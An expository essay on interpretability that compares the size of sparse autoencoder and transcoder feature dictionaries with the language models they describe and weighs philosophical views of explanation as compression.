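# Feature-level explanations that are larger than the neural network they explain

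## Why does a list of a network's features have more entries than the network has neurons?

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Training sets those numbers by many small adjustments, so no programmer chose any of them for a reason, and inspecting them one at a time reveals very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network computes by splitting it into parts that people can understand. They often list the network's features, which are the properties of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is a surname". In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) produced lists of up to 131,072 features for a single layer of 512 neurons in a small language model.

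### One small layer

A layer with three inputs and two outputs typically computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, called a bias. It therefore needs six weights and two biases. These eight numbers are the layer's parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The two outputs are its activations, which change with the input. The layer's width is the number of its activations, here two. Most networks also pass some of these sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An output with such a function attached is a neuron.

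A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Two neurons are enough to form a circuit. If the first computes ReLU(x) and the second computes ReLU(−x), the sum of their outputs is the absolute value of x.

Some neurons stand for one feature, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to a mix of features, are common in language models. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features in directions rather than in individual neurons. The two activations of the small layer are the coordinates of a point in a plane, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and a feature can correspond to an arrow pointing anywhere in the plane. When several features are active at once, the layer adds their arrows, each scaled by the strength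 of its feature.

Defining a feature is harder. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property a human can understand, would exclude chemistry that nobody has worked out yet but that a protein-folding network may use. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. This definition also refers to a network larger than the one under study.

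### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that the reading for one feature includes some of another.

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest interesting case. They represent three features as directions of length one in the plane, at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They set the small layer's biases to zero and leave out its ReLU, so the activations are the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, they multiply the activations by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add the products, and apply a ReLU to the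 result.

| Strengths of the three features | Activations | Reading before the ReLU | Reading after the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is exact, because that feature's overlap with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

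Whether overlapping three features is better than dropping one depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature has strength 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Exactly two of them then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and the average squared error is about 0.00015 per input. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third produces an error of 1 whenever the third is active, or 0.01 on average, which is about 66 times as much. In general, if p is the share of inputs on which a feature is active, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ with overlap and p with one feature dropped. When p is small, p² is much smaller than p, so overlapping gives less error. When features are active half the time, overlapping gives more error than dropping one, 0.56 against 0.50.

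Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without any instruction to do so. Their toy model squeezes a list x of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, is used to recover the feature values. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² between each feature's true and recovered values, weighted by the feature's importance and summed over all features. When a model with two dimensions was trained on five features that were always active, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features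 in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU from the second line, the model kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so this interference adds no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias b also cancels small positive interference, such as that between neighbouring corners of the pentagon. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature account for more of the total error.

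Real layers are thousands of dimensions wide, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its width.

A mixed neuron is not proof of superposition, though, so the case for superposition in language models rests on other evidence as well and is harder to make. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons still came out mixed, because a language model can predict text better by representing several features imprecisely than by representing one feature exactly.

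### From activations to a dictionary

Unlike the features of a toy model, which the experimenter chose, the features of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers have to estimate their directions from the model's activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations by combining a few learned directions.

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record the activations of one layer; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion such records. For each recorded vector x, the SAE's encoder computes one number per ingredient:

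fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here Wₑ is a matrix with one row per ingredient, and b_d and bₑ are biases. The decoder then multiplies each fᵢ by a direction dᵢ of its own and adds everything up:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Nothing so far keeps the number of active ingredients small. The loss does that:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes all activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to exactly zero during training, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same loss and explains that the directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the directions. Some later designs drop the penalty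 and keep only the k largest values of fᵢ on each input.

The encoder is deliberately simple. It uses one matrix and a ReLU, which is about as much computation as a layer of the language model can do. Better algorithms exist for finding the few features that make up a vector, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might be too strong and recover features that the model itself cannot access.

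The set of directions dᵢ is called the dictionary, and each entry, together with its activity, is called a latent. The researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Each latent adds a row to the encoder, a column to the decoder and a bias. An SAE with three latents for the small layer above therefore has 6 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 17 parameters, while the layer itself has eight.

An SAE describes the state of a layer but leaves out how the layer got there. A transcoder addresses that. Its usual target is an MLP sublayer, the block of neurons that sits in every layer of a standard language model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it the same design as an SAE, with an encoder, a ReLU, a decoder and a charge on activity, and changed only the target. The transcoder receives what goes into the sublayer and has to predict what comes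 out:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the zᵢ are its latents. It can then stand in for the sublayer. The direct effect of a latent in one layer on a latent in a later layer becomes its activity multiplied by a fixed number, which anyone can compute from the weights of the two transcoders without running an input. With SAEs the same path leads through all the neurons in between, and the connection changes from one input to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues could tell that one latent in the small language model GPT-2 responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, just by checking which word fragments had the strongest fixed connection to it: "kowski" and "owsky" were among the top five.

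Many papers call the entries of a dictionary "features", but these entries are latents, which may or may not match the features of the network itself. Cunningham and colleagues used one symbol for the unknown true features and another for the learned ones, and hoped that every true feature would have a learned one close to it. Low loss does not establish that such a match exists. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined thirteen publicly available transcoders and found that a substantial share of the latents active in late layers closely match single neurons of the original network. The remaining latents varied more from one training run to the next and had moved less from their random starting values. A dictionary with 30 million latents is therefore not evidence of 30 million features, because part of a transcoder's dictionary restates the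 neurons it was supposed to improve on and the rest is less firmly tied to anything in the network.

### The larger network behind the small one

There is still reason to expect the list of genuine features to be long. After studying how networks store features, Elhage and colleagues studied how networks compute with them, training a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The two-neuron circuit described earlier would need 200 neurons to do this. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained layer approximated the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons, with single neurons serving several inputs.

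From results like these, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that the neural networks in practical use are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have a separate neuron for every feature, with only a few active at a time and no interference between them. The real network does roughly the same job with far fewer neurons, but its features interfere with one another. Language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people who are only slightly well known, themselves included, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million of the word fragments a model processes. The rarer the features, the more of them fit into a layer, and the larger the simulated network can be.

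They demonstrated this only in toy models, and wrote that it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Bricken and colleagues, who built their dictionaries on the same idea, took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, we should expect a feature-level explanation to be long. A complete list of features is a list of the neurons in the larger network that the real one simulates, and an account of how the features affect each other is a list of that larger network's weights. Undoing the superposition means writing out in full what the real network holds in compressed form. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of features. If two adjacent layers each have ten times as many features as neurons, there are a hundred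 times as many possible connections between their features as between their neurons.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer language model by writing a separate weight for every connection between its word fragments, text positions, transcoder latents and outputs, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Much of the expansion is noise. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they mark as low-confidence, that overlapping features force the connections between them to overlap too, so the expansion contains connections that no part of the larger network needs. For example, Turner and colleagues found that the strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" promotes "utions" as the next fragment, a continuation that never occurs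 in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. When they deleted the 70% of the weights with the least effect on the model's output, its predictions barely got worse. Even so, they estimate that tens of millions of the weights improve the predictions, several times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of units would need fewer weights, but nobody has found one yet.

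People expect an explanation to be shorter than the thing it explains. These explanations are longer.

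## How large are these explanations next to the models?

The size of a dictionary depends on the width of the layer, d, and the number of latents, m. Each latent in an SAE has an encoder row and a decoder column of d numbers each, so the two matrices hold 2dm numbers. The biases are negligible at realistic widths. A single-layer transcoder has the same count.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of d activations that runs through the stack. A standard block has two sublayers, attention and an MLP. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones and uses four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. The MLP usually has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, for another 8d². The whole block therefore has about 12d² weights.

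An SAE on a residual stream with d dimensions has m = ed latents, where e is called the expansion factor. The SAE holds 2ed² numbers, so it is larger than the block, which has 12d² weights, when e is above 6. A transcoder with the same number of latents imitates only the MLP, which has 8d² weights, so it is larger than the MLP when e is above 4, that is, when it has more latents than the MLP has neurons.

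GPT-2 small has a width of 768, 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for this model with 32,768 latents, an expansion factor of about 43. Each SAE has about 50 million parameters (2 × 768 × 32,768), compared with 7 million in a block. One SAE for every block would total 604 million parameters, nearly five times the whole model. The paper also includes SAEs with 131,072 latents, and a full set of those would have 2.4 billion parameters, or 19 times the model.

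Even the SAEs' 604 million parameters could not replace the model's 124 million, because SAEs describe only the states between the blocks. Transcoders replace the MLPs but leave attention unchanged. The ratios in this section therefore compare a partial explanation with a complete model.

### Dictionaries that write to every later layer

The same feature often appears in several layers, so a separate dictionary for each layer represents it several times. A cross-layer transcoder avoids some of this repetition. Each of its latents reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the output of that MLP and every later one, so a single latent can represent a feature that persists through ten layers.

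This makes the explanation of any one prompt shorter, because fewer latents take part in it, but it makes the dictionary much longer. As Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their collaborators at five research groups explain in a joint review, every latent needs a separate decoder for its own layer and for each layer above. In a model with L layers and m latents per layer, the encoders hold Ldm numbers. A latent in the first layer has L decoders, one in the second has L − 1, and one in the last has a single decoder, so the decoders hold dm × L(L + 1)/2. The total is

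dm × L(L + 3)/2

compared with 2dmL for separate transcoders with the same number of latents. The cross-layer version is (L + 3)/4 times as large, so its disadvantage grows with the depth of the model.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and about 1.2 billion parameters. Separate transcoders with that many latents per layer would have 4.3 billion parameters. The cross-layer version has 20.4 billion, about 17 times as many as the model. A larger cross-layer transcoder, for Google's 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, has 2.5 million latents according to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source library. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, shows about 98,000 of them in a single layer. By the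 formula above, this transcoder has about 85 billion parameters, while the model has 2.6 billion.

The extra decoders improve the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that, in tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the model's computation than separate transcoders with the same total number of parameters. The separate ones were not dramatically worse.

### The dictionaries that researchers have released

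Several organisations have published dictionaries for every layer of a model. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all with 163,840 latents per layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs for seven Qwen models. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a smaller release trained only on programming text.

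The table shows the results of the two formulas for these dictionaries, using the models' published widths. It includes one dictionary per layer. Where a suite offers dictionaries in several widths, the figures are for the largest width available for every layer. The table omits the possible connections between latents, which are far more numerous, and methods that split up the weights instead of the activations.

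| Year | Model and parameters | Latents per layer | Layers covered | Numbers in the dictionary | Times the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4, undisclosed | 16 million | 1 | undisclosed | undisclosed | Gao and colleagues |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, 9.2 billion | 131,072 | all 42 | 39 billion | 4.3 | Google |
| 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion | 98,304, cross-layer | all 26 | 85 billion | 33 | Neuronpedia |
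| 2025 | Qwen3 8B, 8.2 billion | 163,840, transcoders | all 36 | 48 billion | 5.9 | *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 0.27 billion | 262,144 | all 18 | 6 billion | 22 | McDougall and colleagues |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, 27 billion | 262,144 | all 62 | 175 billion | 6.5 | McDougall and colleagues |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B, 1.2 billion | 65,536, cross-layer | all 16 | 20 billion | 17 | Draye and colleagues |
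| 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B, 27 billion | 81,920 | all 64 | 54 billion | 2.0 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 35 billion | 131,072 | all 40 | 21 billion | 0.6 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B, 27 billion | 40,960 | all 64 | 27 billion | 1.0 | *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* |

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4, so outsiders cannot fill in the first row. Each thousand dimensions of width would add 32 billion numbers to the dictionary for a single layer.

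Much of the variation in the table comes from the researchers' choices. McDougall and colleagues used the same number of latents per layer for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, so the ratio falls from 22 to 6.5. They also released narrow dictionaries with 16,384 latents per layer. For the 27-billion-parameter model, these contain 11 billion numbers, less than half as many as the model, and each layer has fewer latents than neurons. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that people who trace circuits may prefer the narrow version, because the wide one gives a richer analysis but can take a lot of computation to use.

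The relative size of an explanation also depends on the model's design. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given word. Such a model can have many parameters and still have a narrow residual stream, here 2,048 dimensions. Its SAEs have an expansion factor of 64, four times that of the other Qwen3.5 dictionary in the table, but are still smaller than the model. This is only a weak advantage, because an SAE on the residual stream describes the experts' combined output and not what happens inside any of them.

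The threshold of 6 is only a guide, even for ordinary models. The Qwen3.8 SAEs have an expansion factor of 8 but are almost exactly as large as the model, which has about 16d² parameters per layer, including its vocabulary tables.

Published totals for whole suites are much higher than these figures and can be misleading. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports over 1 trillion trained parameters for ten models that have about 89 billion between them. But the suite includes several alternative dictionaries for the same layer, with different widths and sparsity levels, and explaining one model wouldn't require all of them.

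### Larger dictionaries are still incomplete

An explanation several times the size of the model may still leave something out. To test this, researchers replace the activations of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word.

How large the damage looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Many papers compare it with the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero. In an invented example, a model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.00 normally, 2.18 with the SAE in place and 12.00 with the activations set to zero. The SAE has then recovered 9.82 of a possible 10.00, or 98.2%. Gao and colleagues report the same score for their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They consider the measure misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly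 that even a very poor explanation scores well.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* favors measuring the pretraining compute recovered. This is the least compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted, as a share of the compute used to train the original model. Language models improve slowly with more training, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. If lowering the loss in the example from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times the compute, the SAE recovers only a tenth of the pretraining compute, even though it recovers 98.2% of the loss. For GPT-4, the figure was about 10%.

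The 10% figure refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE found or the share of its abilities that the model kept. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute can do most of what GPT-4 does on ordinary text, and it probably falls short mainly on rarer and harder material. But the 10% is for a single layer. A full explanation would need a dictionary at every layer, and each dictionary's errors would feed into the next.

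More latents help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of SAEs on GPT-4, measured as the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. For SAEs with 32 active latents on each input, their formula simplifies to

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × m^(−0.163)

With a million latents the error is 0.36, and with 16 million it is 0.30. Halving the second term takes about 70 times as many latents, and the first term stays at 0.20 however large the dictionary is. Allowing 128 active latents lowers this floor only to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a list of directions cannot capture. If the missing part is noise, it may matter little, but the large loss of pretraining compute suggests that at least some of what the SAE misses is useful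 to the model.

A low reconstruction error would not show that an SAE explains a layer, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reproduce every activation vector perfectly by having a separate direction for each. Such an SAE would list the layer's activations without finding any structure in them.

Training can leave some latents in a large dictionary "dead", meaning that they never activate on, say, 10 million word fragments of text. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE, but they note that an earlier Anthropic dictionary with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. The other 22 million still count toward that dictionary's parameters.

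Widening a dictionary adds few live latents that reappear from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values, and counted the latents that appeared in both members of a pair. About 9,800 recurred with dictionaries of 32,768 latents and about 22,000 with dictionaries of a million, so a dictionary about thirty times as large had only a little over twice as many stable latents. The larger count is close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activity.

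They also tested a method without a large dictionary, which kept only the most active of the layer's own neurons on each input and corrected their combined output with one trained matrix. When this replaced the original MLP, the language model's predictions stayed closer to normal than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were much better at isolating narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases, so the extra latents do pick out concepts that single neurons do not, but it is less clear that the model relies on those concepts.

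Even a perfect dictionary would need a description of each latent. Gao and colleagues tested simple descriptions on GPT-2 by replacing every latent's activity with a prediction from short word patterns. At best, the model then did better than one that guesses each word from the previous word alone, but it lost most of what the SAE had preserved. Richer descriptions would presumably do better, but they would also be longer.

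Explaining larger models or rarer features takes even larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, and a dictionary with few latents mostly covers common features.

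## Must an explanation be smaller than the thing it explains?

A dictionary five times the size of GPT-2 fails to explain GPT-2 only if explaining something means compressing it. Some philosophers have held similar views of explanation, and their arguments help us see when it is fair to object to an explanation's size.

### Explaining as compressing

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked whether beliefs are real or just a convenient way of talking about people. He started with a simpler case, a set of pictures each made of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Dennett then added random noise, a little to some pictures and so much to one that the bars disappeared.

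One way to send such a picture is to give the color of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. Another way is to state the rule for the bars and list the dots that break it. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

A rough calculation shows why he needs that last clause. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits to state. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. If noise has flipped nine dots, the rule and its exceptions take about 140 bits, far fewer than 900. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, the list of exceptions alone takes about 2,250 bits, and the bit map looks better. But a cleverer code can record the flipped dots at an average cost per dot of

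−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance that a dot has flipped. For p = 1/4 this is 0.81, so the whole description takes about 780 bits. The bars are still a real pattern, though someone with the clumsier code would have concluded otherwise. At p = 1/2 the cost is a full bit per dot and the rule saves nothing, which is Dennett's verdict on his noisiest picture.

More than one pattern can pass this test on the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's pattern takes longer to state but makes fewer errors. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort each bettor can put in. A narrow dictionary with large errors and a wide one with small errors could both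 be real patterns in the same way.

The test also requires a bit map for comparison, and a neural network has several possible ones. If the data are the network's weights, the weights are the bit map, and most of the published dictionaries fail because they are larger. If the data are activations, the bit map is much larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion vectors of 512 activations each, or about 4 trillion numbers, while their largest dictionary has about 134 million numbers. The explanation could therefore also record which latents were active on each input, and how strongly, and still be smaller than the data.

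*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) counts assumptions instead of bits. Its main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which derives the law connecting a gas's pressure, volume and temperature from the mechanics of its molecules. If the theory did only that, Friedman argues, it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also explain how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they can hold, how planets orbit and how bodies fall. Scientists therefore have fewer facts to accept independently, and Friedman holds that scientific understanding consists in this reduction.

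On this account, an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. A textbook that derives the gas laws from mechanics is much longer than the gas laws, but the extra length is derivation, and the reader has to accept very few assumptions. An SAE's dictionary is a harder case because each entry is a new assumption. An SAE that describes 768 activations with 32,768 latents gives each latent its own direction, and no more general principle predicts those directions. As an explanation of the layer alone, it increases the number of things the reader has to accept. It could still reduce that number as an explanation of the network's behavior on billions of words, if the same latents keep recurring.

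Friedman noticed that such counts are easy to manipulate. Joining four laws with "and" makes one sentence, and any sentence can be split into as many as you like. He therefore counted only statements that are independently acceptable, which roughly means that someone could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without sufficient grounds for accepting another. A law explains its consequences if adding it to them lowers the smallest number of independently acceptable statements needed to express the whole set. Newton's laws pass this test, but two gas laws joined by "and" still count as two, so the combined sentence explains neither. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what independent acceptability is.

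Philip Kitcher criticized this version in 1976 and later developed his own, which counts patterns of argument. On his account, a science explains well when it derives many conclusions by using a few patterns repeatedly, and a pattern loose enough to fit anything does not count. Barnes, a philosopher at Denison University, rejects both versions because he thinks they misdescribe how explanations produce understanding.

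Friedman himself gives an example that counts against equating explanation with compression, although he uses it against a different theory. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm without understanding why it happens. A rule connecting barometer readings to storms would also shorten the weather records, so it is a real pattern by Dennett's test, but it doesn't explain why storms happen. Likewise, a dictionary might compress a layer's activations by picking up regularities in the text that the network doesn't use.

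### The network together with its data

In 2024, interpretability researchers had an argument that centered on what exactly a dictionary describes. It began with *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Lee Sharkey, who did some of the early work on SAEs, proposed judging descriptions of a network by the trade-off between their accuracy and their length. A list of all the weights is perfectly accurate, but it is very long and doesn't help anyone understand the network. He argued that SAEs improve the trade-off because the sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents active on each input, which shortens the description.

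Erik Jenner, another researcher, replied in the comments that he could not see how the description was shorter. An SAE has more latents than the layer has neurons, and putting it into the network makes the network's predictions worse. Measured in disk space, the SAE makes the description longer. Anyone willing to accept worse predictions could shorten the description by training a smaller model. He also argued that a short description of each input is not enough, because an SAE with a huge number of latents could have only one active at a time, which would clearly be no help.

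In *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, Sharkey partly agrees. He accepts that an SAE's description of the network alone is longer than the description the neurons give. But he argues that if networks compute in superposition, they do different computations depending on which features are present, so nobody can understand the network in isolation. He would instead describe the network together with a dataset, written "(network, dataset)". This pair is much larger than the network, so a description of it can be larger than the network and still be a compression.

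This gave him an answer to the case of one latent per input. Such a dictionary grows in proportion to the dataset because every new input needs its own latent. A dictionary of reusable parts grows much more slowly, since a new input is often a new combination of existing parts. For example, 1,000 latents with three active at a time can form about 166 million combinations, which a dictionary with one latent per input would need about 166 million latents to cover.

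Dennett had addressed the same trick in a footnote. Labelling his six pictures A to F and sending a single letter to "describe" one seems to save many bits, but a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the longest of those names take as many bits as the bit map.

Both answers work only if the length of the description includes the size of the dictionary. The usual SAE training loss leaves this size out, because it has no term for the number of latents. So Sharkey's argument supports scoring SAEs by a different criterion from the one researchers train them on. Researchers would need to measure whether SAEs still do well on such a score.

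Sharkey's answer about smaller models is less convincing. He said that a smaller network with the same performance would presumably do more of its computation in superposition, so describing it and its data would take about as much space as before. But Jenner meant a smaller network that performs worse, only as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. With an SAE in one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Efficient training increases the number of parameters and the amount of text together, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, and the weaker model could have about a third as many parameters. That model would be a much shorter description of roughly equal accuracy. Its weakness is that nobody can read it, which is a separate problem from length.

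Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the combined object is so large. By a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, developers train a language model on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the dataset is larger than the network only by a constant factor. Greenblatt added that since everything the network learned came from its training data, understanding its behavior on those data should be enough. Sharkey roughly agreed with the second point but replied that the sizes of the dataset and the network multiply. In his view, a full description of the network with its data lists how each piece of data interacts with each weight to produce each activation.

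For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Greenblatt's count is 21 billion numbers and Sharkey's is about 20 billion billion interactions. (Many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, which makes the constant larger, though it is still a constant.) The counts differ because Greenblatt counts information, while Sharkey counts the steps of the calculation. Anyone with the weights and the text can recompute those steps, so writing them out adds no information.

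This considerably weakens the argument. A complete record of the steps is so redundant that almost any orderly description of them is shorter. The original weights plus the text are far shorter than the record and reproduce it without error. Sharkey is right that a dictionary larger than the network can compress this record, but the network compresses it better, and nobody accepts the network as an explanation of itself. To prefer the dictionary, he needs to restrict the allowed descriptions in a way that rules out "run the network on the text" and admits "these latents are active on this input".

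Jenner asked for such a restriction. He tried several ways of measuring length, from arbitrary computer programs to the number of connections in a circuit, but found none by which SAEs were clearly shorter, even than the original network. He then summarized Sharkey's view: one describes the network as a set of parts, lists which parts are active on each input, and compresses that list, and SAEs make the result especially short. Sharkey accepted the summary. Jenner was still unsure about the words "parts", "active" and "compress". Most of the argument depends on them, and he suspected that nobody yet understood them well, even intuitively. Sharkey said he would welcome a more formal version but did not feel well placed to supply it. Jason Gross, another commenter, proposed using mathematical proofs.

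Sharkey needs a rule for what makes something one part of a network and not two before he can count the parts, much as Friedman needed one to count laws. The choice of rule can greatly affect the length of a description. Sharkey mentions an older method that divides the network's input space into polytopes, regions within which the network behaves as a linear function. There are roughly exponentially more polytopes than neurons, so a description in terms of polytopes is too long to be useful, even though it is in some ways more accurate.

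The exchange also led Sharkey to cross out "explanation" in an earlier comment and write "description", because an explanation involves understanding and he had been talking only about mathematics. A mathematical description breaks the network into objects, and its length is the number of objects. For example, it might list latents 12, 507 and 9,300 as active on a certain input, where the numbers are only labels. A semantic description gives the meaning of the objects, for instance that one of them tracks the grammatical gender of nouns, and its length is the number of words or concepts it needs. An explanation requires both descriptions, and *Sparsify* adds that researchers should test the explanation. If the latent tracks gender, removing it should leave the model unable to choose the right article.

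A description can cover more objects and still be shorter. Suppose, hypothetically, that a layer of 512 neurons represents 4,096 features, each spread over ten neurons. A neuron-by-neuron description has to mention about 80 features for each neuron, or 40,960 in all. A latent-by-latent description covers eight times as many objects but needs only 4,096 short phrases, a tenth as many. Defining each feature once and referring back to it would shorten the neuron-by-neuron description, but the list of definitions would itself be a feature dictionary.

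This seems to be the best argument for accepting a large dictionary, but it depends on the latents having short, accurate labels. Sharkey conceded that he had no formal reason to expect sparsity to produce such labels. It appeared to work, and he assumed, vaguely by his own account, that the data contain sparse features. The evidence from GPT-2 is not encouraging so far, because the simple descriptions that Gao and colleagues tested lost most of what the SAE had preserved.

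### Short answers from a long explanation

Perhaps an explanation's total length doesn't matter much. Programmers want a program's source code even though a compressed archive of it would be shorter. A programmer looking for a fault finds the relevant function, reads fifty lines and ignores the other million. Sharkey makes a similar comparison with software engineers who reconstruct readable code from a compiled program. He hopes that developers will one day release "decompiled" versions of their networks, which compute directly with features and have no superposition.

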